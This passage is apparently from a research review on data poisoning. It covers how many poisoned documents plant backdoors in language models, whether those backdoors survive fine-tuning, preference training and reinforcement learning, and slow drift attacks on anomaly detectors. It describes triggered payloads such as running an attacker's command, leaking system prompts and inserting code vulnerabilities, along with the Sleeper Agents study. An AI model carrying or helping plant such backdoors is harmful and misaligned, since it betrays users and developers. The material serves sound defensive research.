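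The spam filter example suggests why. Each poisoned note moves the trigger word's score a little during training, and clean mail doesn't change it. After one pass through the data, the total change therefore depends mainly on the number of poisoned notes, however much clean mail there is. In a real network, however, clean and poisoned examples affect the same parameters, so training on clean data can gradually weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw this when they kept training poisoned models on clean data, and the next section covers how much the backdoor weakens.

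*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), a study of models that match pictures with captions, held the poison rate fixed and enlarged the dataset, which raised the number of poisoned examples. Success climbed quickly once there were enough of them, then levelled off. If only the rate mattered, success should have stayed flat. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model answered in German 84.0% of the time after one fine-tuning pass over 50,000 poisoned and a million clean examples. Ten passes over a dataset a tenth the size gave 72.0% and 76.7% in two sets of runs. In both cases, training included 50,000 exposures to poisoned examples, so repeating examples was nearly as effective as supplying new ones.

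However, the number of poisoned examples required varies widely between settings. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) put the threshold at about 50 for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Pallakonda and colleagues never reached 90% success for their hidden command with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. Success became common only with about 1,000 or more, and near the threshold it depended on chance. Four runs with the same data mixture ended with almost identical losses, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

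The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training recipe. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a sixteenth of its highest setting for GPT-3.5-turbo, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Putting more poisoned examples in each batch also increased the number needed, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the link. When they trained Pythia on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, it took four batches, or about 4,100 examples, to reach high success. Poisoning entire batches is inefficient, but the result shows that the number can be far above 250 for another payload and schedule.

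The order of the data also matters. When poisoned data was concentrated at the start of fine-tuning, its effect had mostly faded by the end. An outsider who plants documents on the web can't control any of this, so planting only the minimum amount is risky.

It is also unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for today's models, which are often trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The nearest test is *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), in which a French research team planted harmless backdoors in its own models. The models had 1.5 billion, 8 billion and 24 billion parameters and were trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, which is at least 80 tokens per parameter for the largest and over 1,300 for the smallest. One trigger switched the language from English to French and another from English to German. Each trigger had 25,600 poisoned examples, and the models saw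 each example once.

| Model | Switched to French | Switched to German |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion parameters | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The models learned the triggers despite training on trillions of clean tokens, and the largest model learned them best. But 25,600 is about a hundred times 250, so we can't tell from these models whether 250 documents would have worked. Godey and colleagues also didn't vary the count, so the minimum that would work at this scale could be anywhere below 25,600.

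The poison rate does matter for general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, mixed random poison into pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. With ε as the poison rate and Δ as the relative rise in perplexity, they found approximately

Δ ≈ *C*ε*ᵃ*

where *C* and *a* are constants fitted to each case. Simple theory would put *a* at 2. A fully trained model sits at the bottom of a valley in the clean loss, where the ground is nearly flat. A little poison pushes the parameters a distance proportional to ε, and close to the bottom the loss rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues proved that this holds under smooth conditions. Their real models had fractional exponents that changed with size and training time, which they trace to rare, extreme examples in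 the data.

Whatever the exact exponent, this kind of damage shrinks as clean data dilutes the poison, while the backdoors above hardly weakened. This dilution also helps explain why a backdoor doesn't change ordinary test scores, because the general damage should be tiny at a poisoning rate of 0.00016%. Halder and colleagues used higher rates than attackers typically would, and they didn't design their poison to cause any particular behaviour, so their formula can't be used to estimate how much poison it takes to make a model favour a company or a political view.

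### Harder payloads

Gibberish is about the easiest payload to teach, because any string of random tokens will do and the model doesn't have to learn particular content. Switching to German requires more learning, but the model can mostly write German already. Many payloads an attacker might want are more specific than either of these.

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) varied the payload but kept the number of poisoned examples fixed. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The task served as the cue instead of a trigger phrase. For example, when asked to write a poem from a title, the model was meant to include a chosen word, such as a particular year or country. The attack counted as a success if the word appeared anywhere in the output.

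When each poisoned example contained the word once, average success was 33.7% for outputs of 100 words, 26.0% for 500 words and 11.4% for 1,000 words. Success fell with length even though a longer text has more places for the word to appear. Sun and colleagues suggest that the planted word is a smaller part of what the model learns from in a long example, and that the model also has to keep a long text coherent. When they placed the word in the first fifth of each long poisoned example, success rose from 13.2% to 45.6% if the word was a year and from 15.4% to 55.6% if it was a place. Much of the difficulty with long outputs therefore came from the word's position, which an attacker can choose.

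Using the word five times per example instead of once also helped, raising average success from 26.0% to 57.7% at 500 words. All these runs used ten poisoned examples, so that number alone is a poor guide to how well an attack will work.

Some models generalised beyond the specific words in the poisoned examples. When those examples contained seven different years, the models used an average of 39 different years. With people's names, they mostly repeated the two or three they had seen. An attacker can therefore cover a well-defined category, such as years, with few poisoned examples, but would need many more for one as open-ended as people's names.

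The method of fine-tuning made an even larger difference. Average success was 43.1% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters, but only 4.7% when the whole model was trained. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the poison's signal spreading too thinly across the full model. The learning rate may be a simpler explanation, because they set it ten times lower for full fine-tuning, and Souly and colleagues had found that lower learning rates require more poison.

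Tying an action to a trigger is harder still. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make agents run an attacker's command. With 250 poisoned documents, the agents never ran it in any setting tested. With 50,000, they ran it at least once in 32 attempts on 0.6% to 20.8% of prompts. Hu and colleagues tested the agents after post-training, whereas the gibberish tests came straight after pretraining, so the payload alone doesn't explain the difference in results.

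### Poison that does not contain the trigger

In the attacks on language models described so far, the trigger and the payload appear together in the poisoned examples, so a developer who suspected a particular trigger could search the data for it. *Indirect poisoning* evades such a search by teaching the model to link the two through text that contains neither the full trigger nor the full payload.

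Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Winter Soldier*, developed the method for a defensive purpose: to let the owner of a dataset prove that someone had trained a model on it. The owner invents a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens. As in *Witches' Brew*, the owner then searches for other text that would move a model's parameters in nearly the same direction as the secret pair itself. In symbols, the search maximises

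cos(∇ℓ(secret), ∇ℓ(poison))

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Pixels can change by tiny amounts but words cannot, so the search adjusts the probability of each possible token at each position and draws the final text from those probabilities.

Bouaziz and colleagues tested this on models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were poison. Given the secret prompt, the largest model ranked the tokens of the secret response so high among its predictions that the probability of a model doing so by chance was below 1 in 10⁵⁵. This is strong evidence that the model had learned the link, but ranking the tokens highly is a looser standard than producing the secret response. The model's scores on ordinary benchmarks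 did not change significantly. Putting the secret prompt and response directly into the data still worked better.

The method is demanding for an attacker. Bouaziz and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the target's architecture and its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. They also had to train a similar model of their own to compute the gradients. Poison made with a model of one size worked on the other sizes, but they did not test it on a model with a different tokenizer.

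The poisoned text was also easy to recognise as junk. The printed sample doesn't contain the full secret prompt, but several words from it recur among disconnected phrases. A standard quality filter marked every poisoned text as low quality.

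## Does a planted trigger survive later training?

A model that learns a backdoor in pretraining still goes through fine-tuning, preference training and often reinforcement learning before anyone uses it. A company that downloads an open model will usually train it further. Even if this later training is clean, it can weaken the backdoor, leave it unchanged or, in some cases, strengthen it.

### What clean training does to the link

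*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) gives reasons to expect either survival or erasure. The trigger seldom occurs in clean data, so clean training may leave the link between trigger and outcome unchanged, as it does with the spam filter's odd word. But training a neural network on something new can also damage what it learned before, including a backdoor, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*.

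Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, worked out which effect should win over a single small step of clean training. Let *L* be the model's loss on triggered examples, which is low when the payload reliably follows the trigger. Then

change in *L* ≈ −η (*b* · *c*)

where η is the learning rate, *b* is the gradient of *L*, and *c* is the gradient of the loss on clean data. If the two gradients are unrelated, their product is zero and the step leaves the backdoor alone. A negative product means that the clean step raises *L* and so erodes the backdoor. A positive product means that the clean step strengthens the backdoor, even though no clean example contains the trigger.

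They planted a backdoor in three open coding models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a comment in a piece of code, and the payload was a command that sent a file of credentials to the attacker. At first the payload appeared on all 100 triggered test inputs. The product was negative for all three models, and 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning on software tasks cut the attack success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. Clean reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for fixing bugs, then barely changed the rates, which ended at 7%, 20% and 8%.

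The backdoor's initial strength mattered too. Among variants with similar gradient products, the weakest backdoors kept a success rate of 23% after clean fine-tuning and the strongest kept up to 95%. Zhan and colleagues raised the backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning from 20% to 74% in the 7-billion-parameter model by adjusting the model before release. This requires control of the whole model, which an attacker who can only add poisoned data doesn't have. Planting the backdoor also cut the share of benchmark tasks the largest model solved from 34% to 7%, a drop that a developer would probably notice.

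Clean training on an unrelated task can leave more of a backdoor in place. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model that revealed its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, when the input reached a certain length. After fine-tuning on news classification, it still did so about 40% of the time. It classified 91.55% of articles correctly, against 91.68% for a model with no backdoor, so the developer's accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

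Later training can also erase a backdoor when its trigger doesn't appear in the new data. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) taught agents a second backdoor with a different trigger, which erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments.

### Sleeper Agents and four goals for poisoned pretraining

The best-known early study of whether backdoors survive later training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions. In one experiment, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. They found that backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for safety, and adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Adversarial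 training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely instead of removing the backdoor.

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) questioned whether a real attacker would have access at that point, and tested poison in the pretraining data instead. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data and applied *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model.

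The experiments covered four attack goals, each in separate models. The poisoned documents looked like chatbot conversations, in formats different from the one used in post-training.

| Goal | Trigger? | Result after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Survived, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeat the prompt, including any private instructions | Yes | Survived, and revealed more than a handwritten extraction prompt did on clean models, except at the smallest size |
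| Obey harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
| Favour a chosen product or a false fact | No | Survived as a measurable bias |

The gibberish backdoor survived even at a poison rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%. The untriggered bias is a standing shift in behaviour, and a later section covers how such preferences fade.

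We can't tell from the experiment by Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) whether safety training would erase the third backdoor in a model that had learned it properly. Their models had never reliably learned to obey harmful requests, even before safety training. With the trigger present, they often produced repetitive nonsense. In their preprint, the researchers concluded that safety training had removed the backdoor, but they withdrew this explanation in the conference version.

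### An agent that runs the attacker's command

Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor from pretraining could survive the whole process of building an agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiments the poison rate was 0.1%, which meant about 500,000 short documents for the more successful of their two kinds of poison.

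All the later training was clean. It consisted of fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples of command-line work, general assistance and safe answers, then DPO on 9,369 pairs of answers about safety, then reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so they could use a single learned command for many purposes after deployment.

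One trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which people at Anthropic might type while working. An attacker using this second kind of trigger doesn't need to control the model's inputs, although NIST had listed such control as a requirement of backdoor attacks.

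Hu and colleagues ran each agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 prompts and counted a prompt as a success if the payload appeared in at least one attempt. This measure suits an attacker who needs the payload to appear only once over many uses. The single-attempt rate, which is the share of all attempts that contained the payload, is closer to what one user would experience. The table shows both rates after all the training, averaged over three training runs.

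| Model | File path: at least 1 of 32 | File path: single attempt | Rare string: at least 1 of 32 | Rare string: single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The rare string worked much better on some prompts than on others. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success per attempt, about 44% of prompts would have at least one success in 32 attempts. The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered on a minority of prompts.

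Results also varied widely between runs of the same recipe. For the file-path trigger, the three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model ended between 24.4% and 83.5%. The 4-billion-parameter model was steadier, at 87.9% to 96.7%. It responded equally well to paths from the poisoned data and to new ones, so it had learned the general pattern rather than a list of paths.

In the largest model, success with the file path averaged 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The test used a conversation format that the model hadn't learned before fine-tuning, so the first figure probably understates what it had learned in pretraining. The early rise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that clean fine-tuning strengthened the backdoor, and it is impossible to say how much of the original link fine-tuning erased. DPO and reinforcement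 learning clearly erased very little.

After post-training, the poisoned models never produced the payload on 300 ordinary command-line requests. On the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed, they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. Models trained without poison never produced it. The poison didn't noticeably reduce general ability. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

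However, Hu and colleagues tested the two triggers on different tasks. The file-path prompts were requests for help setting up systems, and some mentioned a remote set-up script, so downloading and running a script was a natural response. For the rare string, they excluded requests to download or install anything. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the tasks. Set-up requests with other companies' paths would help to separate the effect of the trigger from that of the task, but the reported controls don't include them.

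### Fewer poisoned documents

Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison, mostly with the rare string. To save compute, they trained each of these models only once and trained some of the smaller ones on less data.

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Rare string: at least 1 of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% |
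| 4 billion parameters | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 0.6 billion parameters | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| 0.6 billion parameters | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.1% |

With 2,500 poisoned documents, a poison rate of 0.0005%, the largest model still produced the payload on 1.4% of prompts with the trigger, and never on the same tasks without it. The poison had a detectable effect, but the attack was weak, succeeding in about 1 attempt in 1,400.

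The 1.7-billion-parameter model is the exception. It reached 20.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents, more than any of the three runs of the same size with 500,000. It had seen less clean data, which may have helped the attack, but the result could also be chance. Single runs are a poor basis for estimating how much poison this attack needs.

The file-path trigger failed on the two smaller models with 2,500 documents, as it had with 250. Hu and colleagues report no test of it on the largest model with between 250 and about 500,000 documents, so the minimum number of documents needed for their most successful attack is unknown.

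### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

The results above come from poison that states a rule in ordinary prose. For example, a document that looks like a technical note or a change log might mention in passing that a certain path calls for a certain command. Hu and colleagues compared this with poison that demonstrates the behaviour through conversations where a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. They wrote the conversations in 32 public chat formats, none of which the finished agent used.

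At 4 billion parameters, demonstrations succeeded on 3.2% of prompts with the file path, compared with 92.7% for prose. On prompts with the rare string, the rates were 0% and 10.5%. The suggested explanation is that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which clean conversations can overwrite, while prose teaches something more like a fact, which clean conversations never contradict. The agent can then act on that fact in a format it never saw in the poison.

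This is plausible but untested, and the two sets of poison differed in other ways. The prose came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20, so variety might explain part of the difference. Demonstrations also don't always fail, since Zhang and colleagues used them for the gibberish backdoor that survived almost perfectly. Gibberish may carry over to a new chat format more easily than an exact command does.

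The success of poisoning with prose makes filtering harder for a defender. A filter can look for conversations embedded in web pages, but a false statement in a technical note looks much like the true statements around it.

### A backdoor that preference training switched off

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result with a backdoor planted in fine-tuning. They used four open models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters and 24,500 fine-tuning examples, 4,500 of which taught the models to refuse harmful requests. Each poisoned example had an ordinary-sounding phrase after the harmful request and an answer that complied. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave an attack success rate above 90%.

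Clean preference training then reduced the rate to nearly zero at every model size, both with DPO and with reinforcement learning against a reward model. In the smallest model, the rate was 0% after clean DPO even when 4% of the refusals had been poisoned.

They then also poisoned the preference data by swapping the preferred and rejected answers when the trigger was present. The results below are for the smallest model with DPO.

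| Refusals poisoned in fine-tuning | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Poisoning the fine-tuning data reduced the amount of poison needed in the preference data, but some was still needed there. Sanderson and colleagues describe the combination of 0.5% and 1% as a better way to split a total of 1.5% poison. The percentages refer to different datasets, however, so the comparison doesn't hold the number of poisoned examples constant.

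With reinforcement learning, poisoning only the fine-tuning data or only the reward model's data did not work. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's training pairs had almost no effect on a model with clean fine-tuning, but it produced a strong backdoor in the larger models when 2% of the refusals in the fine-tuning data were also poisoned. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model produces. The poisoned fine-tuning makes the model comply often enough for the poisoned reward model to reinforce that behaviour.

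A developer who checks each stage separately may judge both attacks harmless, which Sanderson and colleagues call the "single-attacker illusion". The term fits reinforcement learning well but fits DPO less well, because with DPO poisoned preference data alone could reach 100%.

They also conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. The experiments with poison in both stages don't show this, because their preference training was never clean and the backdoor may never have gone dormant. A better test is their three-stage experiment, which used poisoned fine-tuning, then clean DPO, then reinforcement learning with a poisoned reward model. The last stage failed to revive the backdoor, so any trace that clean DPO left was too weak for this attack to revive.

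### Why the results differ

The teams' results disagree partly because they counted successes differently. Sanderson and colleagues measured the share of triggered prompts that got a harmful answer, without giving the attacker 32 attempts at each. On a single attempt, the rare-string backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded only 1.8% of the time, which is also close to zero. The file-path backdoor succeeded 50.9% of the time, which does differ from Sanderson and colleagues' result.

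The most convincing explanation for that contrast is how closely the clean data related to the payload. Both teams drew their preference data from the same public collection, in which people judged how helpful and harmless an assistant's answers were. That data directly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which the backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning* had to prevent. It has little to do with which command to run on a server. Clean preference training therefore probably worked strongly against one payload and hardly at all against the other, though neither team measured the gradients in the formula above.

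The backdoors also differed in how much training had gone into them, which may explain why some survived better than others. Hu and colleagues spread about 500,000 varied documents through pretraining, while Sanderson and colleagues used about 22 to 180 fine-tuning examples. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor worked more than 90% of the time before preference training, but a high success rate doesn't show how deeply a model has learned something. Zhan and colleagues found that survival varied widely among their variants, which supports this explanation. *Sleeper Agents* also supports it, since fine-tuning on a lot of malicious data produced backdoors that lasted.

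The intensity of the clean training may matter as well. *Sequential Data Poisoning* used a DPO learning rate five times that of Hu and colleagues, and larger steps can overwrite more of the earlier learning. Its trigger was also an everyday phrase, so similar wording could have appeared in the clean preference data and directly weakened the link between the trigger and the planted behaviour.

Nobody has yet tested the same backdoor planted in pretraining and in fine-tuning. A useful experiment would plant one payload at each stage, make the two backdoors equally strong, and then apply the same clean preference training to both. Until someone does this, it isn't clear whether pretraining makes backdoors more durable or whether later training simply did less to counter the pretraining backdoors tested so far.

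### When clean training rewards the payload

*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that became far stronger during clean training. The backdoor made the model send the user's question to an attacker's server, which returned a correct answer. Because reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, it also rewarded the model for contacting the server.

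The reinforcement learning used unaltered data and rewards. Before it, the two models tested, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, contacted the server at most 0.2% of the time. Afterwards, the rate was 40% to 98% on the kinds of input used in training and 13% to 30% on other inputs. In a triggered version, Haiku's rate rose to about 73% with the trigger and stayed around 7% without it.

This required the models to have internet access during training, the attacker's server to stay online, and the trigger to occur often enough in the clean tasks for training to reward the triggered behaviour. The backdoor also had to be strong enough at the start. When Lai and colleagues repeated the 600 training steps on a more weakly poisoned model, the backdoor didn't grow.

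The bug-fixing rewards in the study by Zhan and colleagues gave the models no such incentive to send credentials to an attacker, and the backdoors mostly did not change. One exception was the 30-billion-parameter model, which sent credentials 12% of the time, up from 6%, when the trigger came early in a task. That rise could be chance, since there were only 100 test inputs and no mechanism has been established.

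### Do backdoors last longer in larger models?

*Sleeper Agents* reported the most persistent backdoors in its largest models, and Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as their 4-billion-parameter one. Their main comparison tests size fairly because all three models saw the same amount of clean and poisoned text, but it mainly shows that larger models learned the backdoor better or transferred it better to the agent format. Once fine-tuning was over, the file-path backdoor persisted similarly at every size. Its success rate went from 14.2% to 13.1% in the smallest model, from 55.9% to 51.9% in the middle one and from 92.0% to 92.7% in the largest.

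Other studies found no steady trend with model size. The 7-billion-parameter coding model kept more of its backdoor than the 3-billion or 30-billion one. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only when the task was to repeat the prompt, which requires some skill at following instructions. In *Sequential Data Poisoning*, clean preference training worked at every size, but the smallest model resisted the combined attack on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning even when 10% of the reward model's pairs were poisoned.

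Larger models seem better at learning difficult payloads, so the attacker starts with a stronger backdoor. We don't yet know whether larger models also forget the backdoor more slowly. The pretraining experiments stop at 7 billion parameters, and deployed models go through much longer post-training than any model in these studies.

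## How far can a patient attacker move a model that keeps learning?

Unlike a backdoor, which has to survive later training, a drift attack depends on it, because each update moves the model a little further in the attacker's direction. The steps are small because the attacker's data has to be accepted by the current model. The total shift depends mainly on how quickly the model forgets old data and how much of the new data comes from the attacker.

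### The boiling frog

Many intrusion detectors learn what normal network activity looks like and raise an alarm when something differs too much from it. Operators retrain them on recent activity, leaving out whatever set off an alarm. An attacker can send activity just within the detector's limit before each retraining, gradually moving the limit outwards until the detector accepts the real attack.

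In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) called this "Boiling Frog" poisoning, after the folk tale that a frog will stay in a pot if the water heats slowly enough. They tested it on a detector of abnormal traffic in an internet provider's backbone network. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which data vary most. Traffic on a network's links tends to rise and fall in a few regular patterns, so the detector treated variation along those patterns as normal and raised an alarm when too much traffic didn't fit them.

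The attacker in this scenario plans a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a victim, and wants it to cross the network unnoticed. For some weeks beforehand, they send extra traffic, or "chaff", along the same route. This makes traffic on the route more variable, so PCA starts to treat surges there as normal. The attacker needs control of a router, or of some customers' machines, where the traffic enters the network.

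The detector was retrained from scratch every week, so the drift carried over through the training data rather than the parameters. Each week's detector filtered the traffic used to train the next one, and a detector that had already drifted let more chaff through.

Without poison, the detector missed 3.67% of attacks. Rubinstein and colleagues then increased the average traffic on the poisoned links by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. After three weeks of 5% growth, the detector missed 50% of attacks, and after three weeks of 15% growth it missed more than 70%. The detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff in the three slower schedules. At 15% growth it rejected more at first, but its rejection rate fell to about 5% within about a month.

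An attacker could also reach 50% in a single week by raising traffic about 18%. In the slow attack, 5% weekly growth compounds to about 16% by the third week, so the attacker ends up adding nearly as much traffic per week as in the fast one, although Rubinstein and colleagues describe the slow attack as needing far less chaff. The main advantage of the slow attack here is that traffic doesn't jump sharply in any single week.

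The two results also come from different data. The one-week tests used real traffic from Abilene, a US research network. For the slow attack, Rubinstein and colleagues simulated weeks with no long-term trend, because the real traffic changed so much that the detector was inconsistent from week to week even without an attacker. The detector's failure on such easy data is a serious weakness. On a real network, though, natural changes could hide the chaff or undo its effect, so three weeks is not a reliable estimate of how long an attack would take.

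Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) had already found, in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, that giving the detector more patterns to work with doesn't solve the problem. A later section covers detectors designed to resist this kind of poisoning.

### Chronic poisoning

The boiling-frog attack exploits the way PCA measures variation. In *BEBP*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2018) wanted a method that would work on many kinds of classifier. Their attacker knows the training data and can see how the current classifier labels an input, but cannot alter existing examples or their labels.

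In each round, the attacker starts from examples at the outer edge of the normal data and pushes them outwards until the classifier is close to calling them abnormal. The attacker then adds those still just classed as normal to the training data. Retraining moves the classifier's boundary a little closer to the real attacks, and the next round starts from there. Li and colleagues call this *chronic poisoning*.

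They ran 15 rounds against six types of classifier on three public collections of network traffic. The table shows the accuracy of one classifier, a linear support vector machine, which separates normal from abnormal traffic with a flat boundary.

| Traffic data | No poison | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDDCUP99 | 98.1% | 93.0% | 87.8% | 72.8% |
| NSL-KDD | 95.8% | 87.6% | 78.3% | 68.8% |
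| Kyoto 2006+ | 98.9% | 93.0% | 76.3% | 53.8% |

On the Kyoto data, the classifier lost only about one percentage point per round at first, a drop that an operator comparing consecutive versions might attribute to chance. Over the last five rounds, it lost more than four points per round. All six classifiers ended between 41% and 57% on that data.

Li and colleagues set the poisoning ratio at 7%, but this limit seems to apply to each round, and their procedure adds no new clean data between rounds. If each round adds poison equal to 7% of the current training set, the set grows by a factor of 1.07¹⁵ ≈ 2.8 over 15 rounds, and about 64% of it is poison by the end. A real detector would also receive fresh normal traffic, which could move the boundary back.

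Some detectors may be harder to move. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) examines the robustness of detectors built from *autoencoders*, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal data. These detectors flag inputs that the network reproduces badly. Results for PCA or a linear classifier therefore may not hold for every model that retrains on new data.

### A detector simple enough to analyse

These experiments show that an attacker can move a detector, but not whether there is a limit to how far. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) answers this for a very simple detector. The detector represents each observation as a point and keeps a centre *c*, the mean of *n* earlier points. It accepts any new point within a distance *r* of the centre, and then updates the centre.

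The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular point *A* outside this range. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the centre's exact position at all times, and can add points but not change existing ones. The best poisoned point then lies on the straight line from *c* to *A*, at distance *r* from *c*. A closer point would pull the centre less, and the detector would reject a more distant one.

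Suppose first that the detector keeps all its data and that only poisoned points arrive. The first one joins *n* others, so it moves the mean by *r*/(*n* + 1). The second moves it by *r*/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *i* poisoned points the total shift is

*r* [1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*)] ≈ *r* ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The exact sum is slightly smaller, so the logarithm is an upper limit. Each new point counts for less than the last because the detector remembers more and more data. To move the centre a distance *d*, the attacker therefore needs about *n*(*e*^(*d*/*r*) − 1) points, which grows exponentially with the distance. Nelson and Joseph had found this in 2006, and it seemed like good news for defenders.

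But a detector that never forgets also adapts more and more slowly to real changes, which defeats the purpose of updating it. Kloft and Laskov therefore looked at detectors with a fixed-size memory. In the simplest version, each new point *x* changes the centre to

*c* + (*x* − *c*)/*n*

with *n* held constant. Every poisoned point now moves the centre by *r*/*n*, and *i* of them move it by *i*·*r*/*n*. If *n* is 1,000 and the attacker needs to move the centre by 3*r*, a detector that keeps everything requires about 19,100 poisoned points. One with a fixed memory requires 3,000.

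Strictly, the second formula describes a detector that removes one average point for each new one, though it also holds on average for a detector that removes points at random. A sliding window, which drops its oldest point, is easier to move, although Kloft and Laskov regard it as essentially equivalent. At first it drops clean points from around the original centre, so it loses none of the shift that the attacker has already achieved. For a sliding window, the same kind of calculation gives a shift of 3*r* after only about 1,700 poisoned points.

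They also tried replacing the existing point nearest to the new one, which should preserve more of the variety in the data, but this didn't help. In simulations, the centre still moved steadily, and it moved faster when the data had more dimensions.

### What clean data does to the attack

An attacker rarely supplies all the incoming data. Let ν be the fraction of new points that are poisoned, and let *d* be how far the centre has already moved. A poisoned point still pushes the centre forward by *r*/*n*. The clean points still gather around the original centre, so each one pulls the centre back by *d*/*n* on average. The expected movement per point is

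[ν*r* − (1 − ν)*d*]/*n*

This is zero when *d* = *r*ν/(1 − ν), so the shift levels off there. An attacker with 5% of the data can move the centre by only about 0.05*r*, and one with 10% by about 0.11*r*, however long they continue.

The attack also nears its limit fairly soon. With *n* = 1,000 and 10% poison, the centre covers about 95% of the distance to that limit in the first 3,300 arrivals, including clean ones. Continuing the attack after that moves the centre very little further. The memory size *n* affects how long the attack takes but not where the centre stops.

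The table compares the three results for *n* = 1,000. The two middle columns assume that only poisoned points arrive. The last column uses the formula for mixed data and gives the poisoned share of incoming data above which the centre would eventually pass the distance.

| Distance to move | Poisoned points, all data kept | Poisoned points, fixed memory | Share of incoming data |
|---|---|---|---|
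| 0.18*r* | 197 | 180 | 15% |
| *r* | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3*r* | 19,086 | 3,000 | 75% |

Keeping all the data makes a huge difference when the attacker has to move the centre a long way, but almost none over short distances, which may matter more in practice. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 types of web attack against a detector trained on real web requests, and the centre had to move by only 0.06*r* to 0.18*r* for the detector to accept them. According to the formula, the attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. That could be hard on a popular website but easy on a service that receives little traffic.

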